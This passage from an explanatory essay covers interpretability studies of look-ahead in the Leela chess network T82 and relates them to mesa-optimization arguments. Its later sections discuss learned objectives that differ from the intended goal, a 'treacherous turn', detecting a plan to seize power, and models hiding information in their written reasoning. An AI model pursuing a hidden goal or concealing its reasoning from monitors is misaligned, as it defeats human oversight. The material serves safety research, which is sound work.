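$$h' = \operatorname{Norm}\big(\alpha h + \operatorname{Attention}(h)\big), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \operatorname{Norm}\big(\alpha h' + \operatorname{FeedForward}(h')\big),$$

where Norm rescales the numbers and $\alpha$ is about 2.34. To read a move after layer 6, for example, Sandmann and colleagues set the attention and feed-forward outputs of every later layer to zero. They keep the rescaling and pass the result to T82's ordinary policy output.

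Some other versions of the logit lens train a small converter for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. This converter would tend to hide the disagreements the study was looking for between a middle layer and the final choice. The untrained version also has a weakness, because training never required the activations after layer 6 to make sense as a choice of move.

The moves get better in deeper layers, so the method picks up something real. The researchers held a tournament among the 16 resulting players, one for the input and one for each layer.

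| Part of the network | Rating at the start | Rating at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to layer 5 | 351 | 993 | 642 |
| Layer 5 to layer 11 | 993 | 1117 | 124 |
| Layer 11 to the final output | 1117 | 2268 | 1,151 |

The last three layers account for 60% of the total gain and also reorder the moves. On 10,000 positions from computer games, a layer's ranking of the moves had little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12.

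The 2025 version of the study points out that the late improvement occurs in layer 12, where the attention head L12H12 also works. Look-ahead could explain the improvement, but late layers may improve every kind of judgement. Litman found something like this in Maia-3, where raising the rating input shifted the work towards deeper layers for forks, quiet moves and even blunders. Moves that left a piece to be captured shifted by 0.21 to 0.32 of a layer, although they became much less likely. In sacrifice puzzles, the solution shifted no further than the best other move. Maia-3 is only an indirect guide to T82, but stronger play can evidently depend more on late layers without any special role for tactics.

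### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the final output. They collected 8,648 of these puzzles from Lichess, using conditions similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. One condition was that T82 had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so it could play the rest of the combination.

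Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 45.6% end in mate. In 98.3% of them, the solution starts with a forcing or risky move (a capture, a check or a sacrifice), but in 68.3% T82 plays a quiet move instead. The same kind of forgetting appeared in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but the researchers investigated its causes only in T82.

In one example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing mate. The table shows how T82's probabilities change. The three other queen captures all lose, as do the three quiet moves (two by the queen and one by a rook) that end up with the highest probabilities.

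| Read out after | Queen takes f1 | Three other queen captures | Three quiet moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (the first) | 45.7% | 52.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 43.9% | 0.1% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 29.8% | 0.7% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.6% | 75.0% |

The probability that the network assigns to the winning move falls from nearly one to nearly zero in two layers. If the network had stopped after layer 12, it would have played that move.

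Leela probably did not learn to reject these moves by matching a search that also missed the solutions. The researchers ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings from T82's training. On average it spent 93.1% of its visits on the right move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favoured the solution. By the measure that training uses, layer 13 was closer to the target than the final output in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones.

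The final layer usually helps, adding about 600 rating points overall, but it makes the network's choice of move worse in the forgotten puzzles.

### Repeating the look-ahead tests

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original study's three tests on the forgotten puzzles to find out whether T82 was still looking ahead. They patched single squares, cut a link in L12H12 and trained probes to read the 3rd move. T82 doesn't play the right move in these puzzles but still gives it some probability, so an intervention can lower its log-odds.

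The results looked much like those for solved puzzles. Patching the squares of later moves had an unusually large effect. Cutting L12H12's link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting this link had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. In the queen example, it reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

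The probes identified the third move's square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes trained on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles rather than from weaker look-ahead.

The researchers also tested other heads that *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* had linked to look-ahead. L12H17 and L13H3 behaved like L12H12, but cutting the corresponding links in L11H10 and L11H13 had no visible effect.

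Sandmann and colleagues conclude that T82 "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". The tests support the more limited claim that information about later moves still affects how T82 rates the right move. They do not establish that this information is why the right move ranked highest in the first place.

### Checks and captures

In the queen example, the four captures by the queen together had 98% of the probability after one layer, even though three of them lose. One layer is hardly enough to work out a forced mate. The early layers apparently just favour capturing with the queen, and the right move happens to be one of those captures.

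The study gives full layer-by-layer figures for six forgotten puzzles. In three of them, the solution was already the top choice after the first layer. The right move can also become the top choice at any of 15 points before the final output. If the early layers favour captures and checks, and nearly all the solutions are captures, checks or sacrifices, many puzzles will count as forgotten even if T82 never calculated the line.

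The figures for later layers look more like calculation. In the queen example, a losing capture on h2, which also gives check, kept more than 23% of the probability from layer 2 to layer 11. It then fell to 3.3% in layer 12, while the winning capture rose from 60.3% to 88.3%. Something in layer 12, plausibly L12H12, distinguished the winning capture from the similar-looking losing one. In another puzzle, a pawn sacrifice rose from 0.8% after layer 12 to 41.9% after layer 13, where it became the top move, then fell to 11.2% in the final output. A simple preference for checks would not explain such a late rise.

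The right move was still the top choice after layer 13 in only 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, or 44%. In the rest, it led only at some earlier point, possibly before L12H12 had run. So fewer than half of the forgotten puzzles can be cases where look-ahead finds the solution and the last layer discards it.

### How often the lead depends on look-ahead

Sandmann and colleagues tested this smaller group more directly. They first identified puzzles where look-ahead seemed to be present, using the criterion that patching the 3rd move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. Of the forgotten puzzles they could use for patching, 85.9% met this standard. The threshold is fairly low, because a random square usually has nothing to do with the tactic.

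This left 2,068 puzzles in which the network seemed to look ahead and the right move led after layer 13. The researchers then cut particular links and checked whether the right move lost its lead.

| What they cut | Right move lost the lead |
|---|---|
| L12H12's link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's | 29.9% |
| All of L12H12's other links | 9.8% |
| Only the strongest of L12H12's other links | 5.8% |
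| The 3rd-to-1st link in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other link in both heads | 7.5% |

The controls are not zero because the right move often led only narrowly, with a median probability of 39%. The link between the two moves still had a far larger effect than the controls. This is good evidence that, in a substantial share of these puzzles, T82 put the right move first partly because of information about the 3rd move.

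The right move kept its lead in 70% of the puzzles without the link in L12H12, and in more than half without either link. The researchers argue that the shares in which it lost its lead, 29.9% and 44.4%, are lower bounds, because the same information can reach the 1st move's square by other routes. The rise after the second cut supports them, since L13H3 evidently makes up for some of what is lost in L12H12. But a general preference for captures and checks could also keep the right move on top in the remaining cases, and the experiment doesn't show how often each explanation applies.

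On the altered boards from the patching experiment, a small change makes the same capture or sacrifice much worse. One could read T82's choice after each layer on these boards and see whether the move still ranks first at some point. If it usually did, it would probably rank first because of how it looks. If it no longer did, the network must have taken the refutation into account. A stored pattern that includes the exception would produce the same result, so the test could distinguish crude heuristics from something more precise, but not patterns from search.

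### The value output before the move

The value output also gives reason for doubt. It favors the right move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, but only when the network runs again on the position after each move. At the puzzle position itself, T82 gives no sign of having found a win.

| | Winning chance at the puzzle position | Winning chance after the right move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 75.6% |
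| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 88.6% |

In p.b.'s test with composed problems, the average winning chance was only about 40% for mates the network solved and 30% for those it missed. The gap is much wider on puzzles closer to those Jenner considered fair. The policy and value outputs agree better on these puzzles, as they should if the network works lines out, although the averages do not separate out positions where the player is already ahead in material.

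Sandmann and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the agreement. If $\pi(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ and $V(s_m)$ is the player's winning chance after it, then a player who chooses moves with these probabilities should win with a chance of

$$V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m).$$

For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side averages 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value output gives directly. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the right move, which still has an average probability of 16.9%. So the value output mostly reflects how likely the network is to play the winning move. A search would take the maximum over moves instead of the average, because one winning move is enough. The maximum would have averaged at least 75.6% on these puzzles.

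The override could still have caused the low estimate, if whatever suppresses the right move also lowers the estimated winning chance. Reading the value output after each layer, as the study does with the policy output, would test this. If T82 had found the win by layer 12 and then discarded it, the estimated winning chance might rise in the middle of the network and fall at the end.

### Turning down the preference for safety

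To explain why T82 drops the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kinds of moves each layer favours. They used Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the program that scores positions on concepts people can understand, such as the safety of each king. If $c(s)$ is the score of position $s$ on one concept and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, the layer's preference for the concept is

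$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big].$$

A layer scores high on own king safety if it favours moves that protect the player's king. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, while the late layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tried to reverse this shift. For each concept and layer, they calculated which small change to the activations would most increase the full network's preference for the concept. They averaged these changes over the game positions and all 64 squares to get one direction, then added or subtracted it while T82 solved puzzles, a technique called steering.

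The best setting weakened T82's response to the opponent's threats at layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles that the researchers had not used to choose the strength of the change. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Changes in random directions had much less effect.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the wrong moves, but weaker evidence that steering lets the network play a solution that look-ahead has already found. On the general set, steering solved 519 extra puzzles but failed 129 that the network had solved without it. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that the set contained about 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 that no layer had solved, so nearly half of the 519 came from the second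 group. Making a network bolder should help on puzzles in general, because the answer is often a forcing move.

To address this objection, the researchers measured how well each of 31 Stockfish concepts distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that distinguished them better tended to work better for steering, but the relationship was only moderate. The opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king all worked better than expected from this relationship. The safety of the player's own king, the fourth concept linked to caution, worked only slightly better than expected.

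Sandmann and colleagues also steered T82 as early as layer 2, which raised the share of puzzles solved to 92.1%. About three quarters of the improvement in the recovered puzzles appeared only in the final layer. The early change mainly kept the final layer from discarding solutions and did little to help the middle layers find them, which supports the idea of an override. How the network produces the override is still unknown, and they list this as a limitation.

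### One influence among several

Forgotten puzzles make it harder to judge a network from its mistakes. On the general set, about two in five of T82's failures (450 of roughly 1,140) were puzzles that some earlier layer had solved. Some of the composed problems that p.b. counted as failures may also be forgotten puzzles. But the right move's lead in a middle layer is not enough to show look-ahead, for the reasons given above. A researcher would need to intervene on the later moves' squares in each failed puzzle to decide whether look-ahead was present.

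If T82 does work lines out, the results don't fully determine which move it plays. In these puzzles it often passes up a line that ends in mate, which a network that simply picked the line with the best outcome would play despite any concern about king safety. Look-ahead seems to raise a move's score, while other parts of the network raise or lower it for other reasons.

An override is easier to explain if the network recalls patterns, since one learned tendency can outweigh another. A stored pattern for a sacrifice might favor the right move, while a broader tendency to keep material and guard the king might oppose it. But the forgotten puzzles would look the same if the network had calculated the sacrifice, so they offer no direct evidence that it recalled a pattern.

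The override doesn't rule out an internal search either, because a short search can make the same mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues limited the full Leela program to eight positions per move, it found the right first move in only 53.7% of forgotten puzzles. With 2,048 positions, it found the move in 99.1%. The program certainly searches, but a small search can't always find the right move when the policy output guiding it strongly favors another. With the policy taken from layer 13 instead, the program found the right move in 75.3% of the puzzles, still using only eight positions. If T82's 15 layers contain a search, it is presumably small too, and would make the same mistake about as easily.

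## What each reading implies for mesa-optimization arguments

Much of the interest in whether T82 contains a search comes from AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argued that training could produce a network that itself runs an optimization process. The paper called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because its optimization is one level below training.

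The worry is that a network may optimize for a different objective from the one its developers intended. Training selects networks by what they do, so this could happen if both objectives lead to the same behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and the two are indistinguishable until it enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects. It might then navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

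### Leela and the definition

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches a space of candidates, such as possible outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, Evan Hubinger called this definition very mechanistic and said optimization is notoriously hard to define.

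The full Leela program is clearly an optimizer, since it generates lines of play, scores the resulting positions with the value output and picks a move based on the scores. But it is not a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote this search. There is some evidence that the network alone meets each part of the definition, but the evidence for each part has a large gap.

| Part of the definition | Shown | Suggested | Untested |
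|---|---|---|---|
| A space of candidates | In many tactical puzzles, T82 uses information about a later move on one line. | The later moves of two rival lines both affect its choice. | Whether it picks out the best reply and the best follow-up within a line. |
| An explicit objective | The value output estimates the result from the current position. | Damage to the look-ahead lowers this estimate too. | Whether anything in the network evaluates the positions at the end of a line. |
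| Selection by that objective | The moves' final scores compete, and the highest wins. | BT4 can score a mating move higher when its rivals look worse. | Whether the scores differ because of where the lines lead. |

To count as an optimizer, T82 would have to arrive at its move scores by evaluating where the moves lead. Scoring every legal move and choosing the highest is not enough, because an image classifier also scores every label and outputs the best one, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers.

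The value output is the nearest thing to an explicit objective, but the policy output does not take it as input. Both outputs draw on the same 15 layers, so a mesa-optimizer would need to evaluate future positions within those layers, early enough to affect the choice of move, and nobody has found such an evaluation. Jenner points out that Leela could search without representing the aim of winning anywhere. It might, for instance, look for lines that end in mate or win a queen. A detector for mate at the end of a line might count as an explicit objective, depending on how strictly one reads the definition.

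Jenner also doubts that the experiments could distinguish a network that is trying to win from one with another aim that usually coincides with winning. T82 sometimes finds a winning line but plays a safer move, so its choices need not follow from any single aim.

Look-ahead along a single line would not meet the definition, even if researchers proved it, because one line leaves no space of candidates to search. At most, the network filters the line, rejecting it if it fails. Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, counts a filter as the most basic kind of selection, but one with little power to optimize because it runs only once.

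### If the look-ahead is a general procedure

If further experiments found a general procedure in T82 that compares lines, this would confirm a prediction that Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019. They wrote that a network able to play chess well without an external search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. At the time, they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems and said it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

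It would also show that ordinary training can produce search in a network that nobody designed to search. The Sokoban network already comes close to showing this, but it can run its layers repeatedly, and Sokoban has no opponent. T82 would show that a network can learn to search within a single pass and allow for an opponent's replies.

A general procedure would also support Hubinger and colleagues' argument about why training should produce a search at all. They begin with a simple model. Suppose a task has $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Training can supply $P$ bits of optimization in total, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. It can spend $f(x)$ of these on building a network that does $x$ bits of optimization for itself whenever it runs, and divide the rest among stored responses. The optimization available in each situation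 is then

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

As an invented example, suppose $P$ is 10,000 bits and each bit of internal optimization requires 100 bits of training. With 10 situations, storing all the responses provides 1,000 bits for each, and using any of $P$ for internal optimization lowers that number. With 1,000 situations, storage provides only 10 bits for each, while using all of $P$ for internal optimization provides 100. Internal optimization becomes the better use of $P$ above 100 situations.

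If a manageable number of tactical patterns covers most of the chess positions that matter, the relevant $N$ is the number of patterns, not the enormous number of positions. In the model, no two situations share a response, but tactical patterns are useful because many positions do. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that $N$ depends on how one divides up the task, and that the time available to the network limits $x$.

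Hubinger and colleagues' other argument is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be much simpler than the full set of answers it produces. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for finding a path, so training might arrive at the general method even if it only ever used that one maze. They name chess, Go and shogi as games where a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well in every position.

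This argument is weaker for T82 than for a conventional program. A programmer writes the search step once and puts it in a loop, but T82's layers share no weights, so training would have to store the step again in each layer that uses it. A commenter on Jenner's post suggested this lack of shared weights might explain why Ruoss and colleagues' networks seemed to gain little from more than about eight layers.

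Hubinger and colleagues also list several pressures against an internal search:

- A limit on running time favours heuristics that training has worked out in advance.
- Training improves a network in small steps, so a half-built search has to be useful before the rest of it exists. Xu and colleagues' graph experiments suggest that this is a real obstacle, since their models could carry out longer searches than they could learn directly.
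- An external search reduces the need for an internal one.

It is unclear how the last of these applies to Leela. External search helps choose moves during games, but the network is trained to predict the result of that search, so a network that could reproduce more of it internally would score better in training. Finding a general procedure in T82 would show that training pressure towards search can produce it even in a network with a fixed number of layers and no loop.

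### Redirecting the search

An internal search with a separate objective might also be useful for safety. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed finding an AI system's search process and its concept of what its developers want, then making that concept the target of the search. This would remove the risk that the system optimizes for the wrong internal objective. The developers would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

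The plan assumes that the system has both a usable concept of the target and a general-purpose search that can be given a new goal. Jenner thinks it "quite unlikely" that Leela has such a search. Any search in Leela would probably be specific to chess, rely on many chess heuristics, and have no place to insert another goal.

The same problem arises in conventional chess programs. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined redirecting Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Its search could still be used for this goal, but its methods for quickly recognising promising moves and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. The full Leela program would have similar trouble if a programmer replaced its evaluation with a count of pawns. The policy output would still direct the search towards moves that win games, so the search would need many more rounds to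 find good moves for the new goal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more general objection in the same discussion. A network can't consider a huge number of plans, so it has to rely on heuristics to suggest a few good ones. If it considers ten plans and picks the best, most of the selection happened when the heuristics narrowed the options to those ten, and changing the final criterion only changes which of them it picks. This would apply to T82, which has room for only a small, selective search. With a new objective, it would still be choosing among moves that looked promising for winning at chess.

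Wentworth replied that heuristics need not be tied to one goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the target, ignoring walls, is a useful guide for any target. Similarly, information about how the pieces move should help with any goal on a chessboard, although a pattern for attacking the castled king would not. Fine-tuning Leela on help mates, as p.b. proposed, would give some idea of how much of its ability carries over when the goal changes.

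In this exchange, Wentworth also treats search and heuristics as compatible. Practical search methods use heuristics to decide where to look, and he expects a trained system to combine general methods for producing heuristics with some heuristics specific to its environment. Finding many patterns in Leela would therefore not be evidence against search in his sense unless no general procedure used them.

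### If it is a library of patterns

If T82 had only a large library of patterns, it would still tend to play winning moves, because training kept the patterns that led to them. But the aim of winning would be spread across all the patterns, each favouring certain moves in certain positions, and there would be no separate objective to find or redirect. Developers could still adjust individual tendencies, as Sandmann and colleagues did when they made T82 less cautious, but to give the network a different goal, they would have to retrain most of what it had learned.

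The network would also tend to fail differently from the agent in the maze example, where the danger is that skill carries over to a new environment but the intended goal does not. A network that relies on recalled patterns should lose its skill when the patterns stop fitting, so in unfamiliar positions it would be more likely to play badly than to pursue a wrong goal well. This is only partly reassuring, because such failures can be hard to foresee. KataGo beat strong human players for years before researchers found that it could not judge a ring of stones.

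If the network has learned a library of patterns, that would also count against the compactness argument in one of its main examples. Search is a compact general strategy for chess, and Leela's training target comes from a program that searches, yet the network would have learned something else. The prediction that strong play without external search requires internal search would be wrong, at least at the level T82 has reached.

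The argument might still hold for recurrent networks or for much stronger play. Hubinger and colleagues also expected most networks of their time to be collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. This is true of T82, so if it relies on a library of patterns, that would contradict what they wrote about chess but not their general account of when to expect a mesa-optimizer.

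### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) draws a related distinction based on when optimization happens. A direct optimizer works out an answer to each new problem as it arises. An amortized optimizer learns from a large set of solved problems, then answers a new one in a single step. Training takes a lot of compute, but that compute is spread over many later uses, hence the word "amortized".

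For Leela, a simplified version of the two would be

$$m^*(s)=\arg\max_m Q(s,m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[-\sum_m n_s(m)\,\ln \pi_\phi(m\mid s)\Big].$$

The search program finds the move $m$ with the highest value $Q$ in the position $s$, and must repeat this search for every position. Training looks for the network weights $\phi$ whose move probabilities $\pi_\phi$ best match the search's visit shares $n_s$, averaged over many positions. After training, the network only has to run once per position.

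By this standard, T82 is an amortized optimizer whatever it computes, because the label describes how it was made. The dispute is about whether amortized training has produced a direct optimizer inside the network, which is how Millidge describes mesa-optimization. Millidge was unsure but thought that a fixed-length forward pass, with no recurrence or support for branching, would make a powerful direct optimizer difficult to build. One commenter objected that nobody really knows what kind of network a direct optimizer needs. The two views are compatible for T82, because 15 layers allow a small search but not a powerful one.

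Millidge argues that amortized optimizers are probably much safer than direct ones. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can do things unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortized optimizer tends to stay closer to its training data, so developers can also influence it through their choice of data. Another commenter replied that one can describe any system as imitating a distribution of data, so the description doesn't make a system benign. If the data includes harmful solutions, an amortized system can learn those too.

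Millidge treats search and recalled patterns as compatible. People act on habit most of the time but can plan when a problem is new and important, and programs such as AlphaGo combine a trained network with a search. On this view, a network that relies mostly on patterns and sometimes follows a short line of moves would be unsurprising, and asking how much each contributes would be more useful than asking which one the network "really" uses.

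### Steering without searching

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the definition of a mesa-optimizer, which he found too narrow. He separates two things that people call optimization. In selection, a system tries out candidates, evaluates them and keeps the best. In control, a system acts in the world, with only one chance at each step, and uses feedback to steer towards a result. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It may have a simple model of where its target is going and still calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives.

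A controller doesn't need an explicit objective. What matters is how well it steers, which we can measure without looking inside. Demski points out that a chess program with a search uses selection to choose each move and also controls the game, since every move counts and it can't take any back.

Under either reading, T82 without its search program is still a good controller. It receives a new position as feedback after each reply. If it relies only on patterns, it is an example of strong control without selection.

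Whether a network searches internally may affect how safe it is. Wentworth raised the possibility that if dangerous intelligence requires a search that can accept new goals, a system without one might not be very dangerous. But stored policies can also pursue goals harmfully. A commenter on Millidge's post noted that training can reward a set of heuristics that together behave as if they were competently pursuing a goal, without any search. The network in the maze could go to the wrong place because it learned to move towards red. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent but unsafe objective.

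Demski thinks that systems start to resemble agents before they contain a search, and that a pure controller could be severely misaligned. But he thinks it would not carry out an explicitly planned "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can safely stop. He adds that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

If T82 has no internal search, that is evidence against being reassured when a system lacks search. It would show that a system can steer towards a difficult goal, against an opponent trying to prevent it, using only what it stored in training. Like the evidence for internal search, this evidence would be limited to one game.

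### "Only mildly useful for AI safety"

Jenner considers the results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He had hoped to find a simple but real example of learned search and to learn whether it arises naturally, but each goal made up only about 10% of his motivation. The usual safety reasons for studying learned search concern general-purpose search with a compact representation of its objective, which he never expected to find in Leela. He was also surprised by how easily the team found evidence of look-ahead without learning much about the algorithm behind it.

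One commenter was more optimistic. If researchers could read the future actions that an AI system bases its present ones on, they might detect that it was planning to seize power, whether or not it had an explicit objective. Jenner agreed that he might have put too much weight on explicit objectives, but he doubted that the methods would transfer, because researchers would lack advantages the team had in chess. The team knew exactly what a state and an action were, so they knew roughly which representations to look for. They could also use much stronger programs to find the correct reason for a move. With an AI system acting in the real world, researchers might not have a single example where they knew for certain why it had acted.

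### How far a result from chess would carry

Leela always has the same objective. Shah noted that when a system has only one goal, training favors heuristics with that goal built in. So even if Leela searches, it may have no separate objective. That absence would be weak evidence about a system that receives a different task with every request, because keeping methods separate from goals is more useful in such a system.

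Chess players can also see the whole position, and every legal move has a known result. Millidge notes that planning becomes much harder with hidden facts, chance events or very many possible actions. These conditions would make an internal search harder to learn and less reliable. But Hubinger and colleagues' simple model predicts that search becomes more valuable as situations become more varied, and the real world is far more varied than a chessboard. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

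T82's training is unusual too, because the network was trained to match the results of a search. Finding a search inside it would show that training can compress an existing search into a network, but not that training can produce one when the only signal is success or failure. The Sokoban network is better evidence that this can happen, because it learned by trial and error with no search to imitate.

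The comparison with language models is the most difficult. Each of their passes also has a fixed number of layers, but a model adds its output to the input for the next pass, so it can use the results of earlier steps. Millidge therefore distinguishes mesa-optimizers within one pass from those that form across several. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare lists chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as a search method alongside Monte Carlo tree search. The apparent limit of seven moves in T82 is little evidence of how far a model can plan in this way. Shah's point about efficiency is also somewhat weaker here, because a model that works on a problem for a long time can try many more plans than one that must answer in a single pass.

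Language models also differ from Leela in their training data. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict people may have to represent how people pursue goals, and could then use the same machinery to pursue its own. Leela learned from games against itself, so it offers no evidence about this route to mesa-optimization.

When a model plans in writing, people can read at least some of the plan, which they can't do with T82's activations. However, Millidge warns that a model might encode extra information in its text that readers would miss, and a single pass might also do some planning that never appears in the text. Methods for finding look-ahead within a pass could help detect that planning, but researchers would first have to make them work without chess's fixed board and known best moves.
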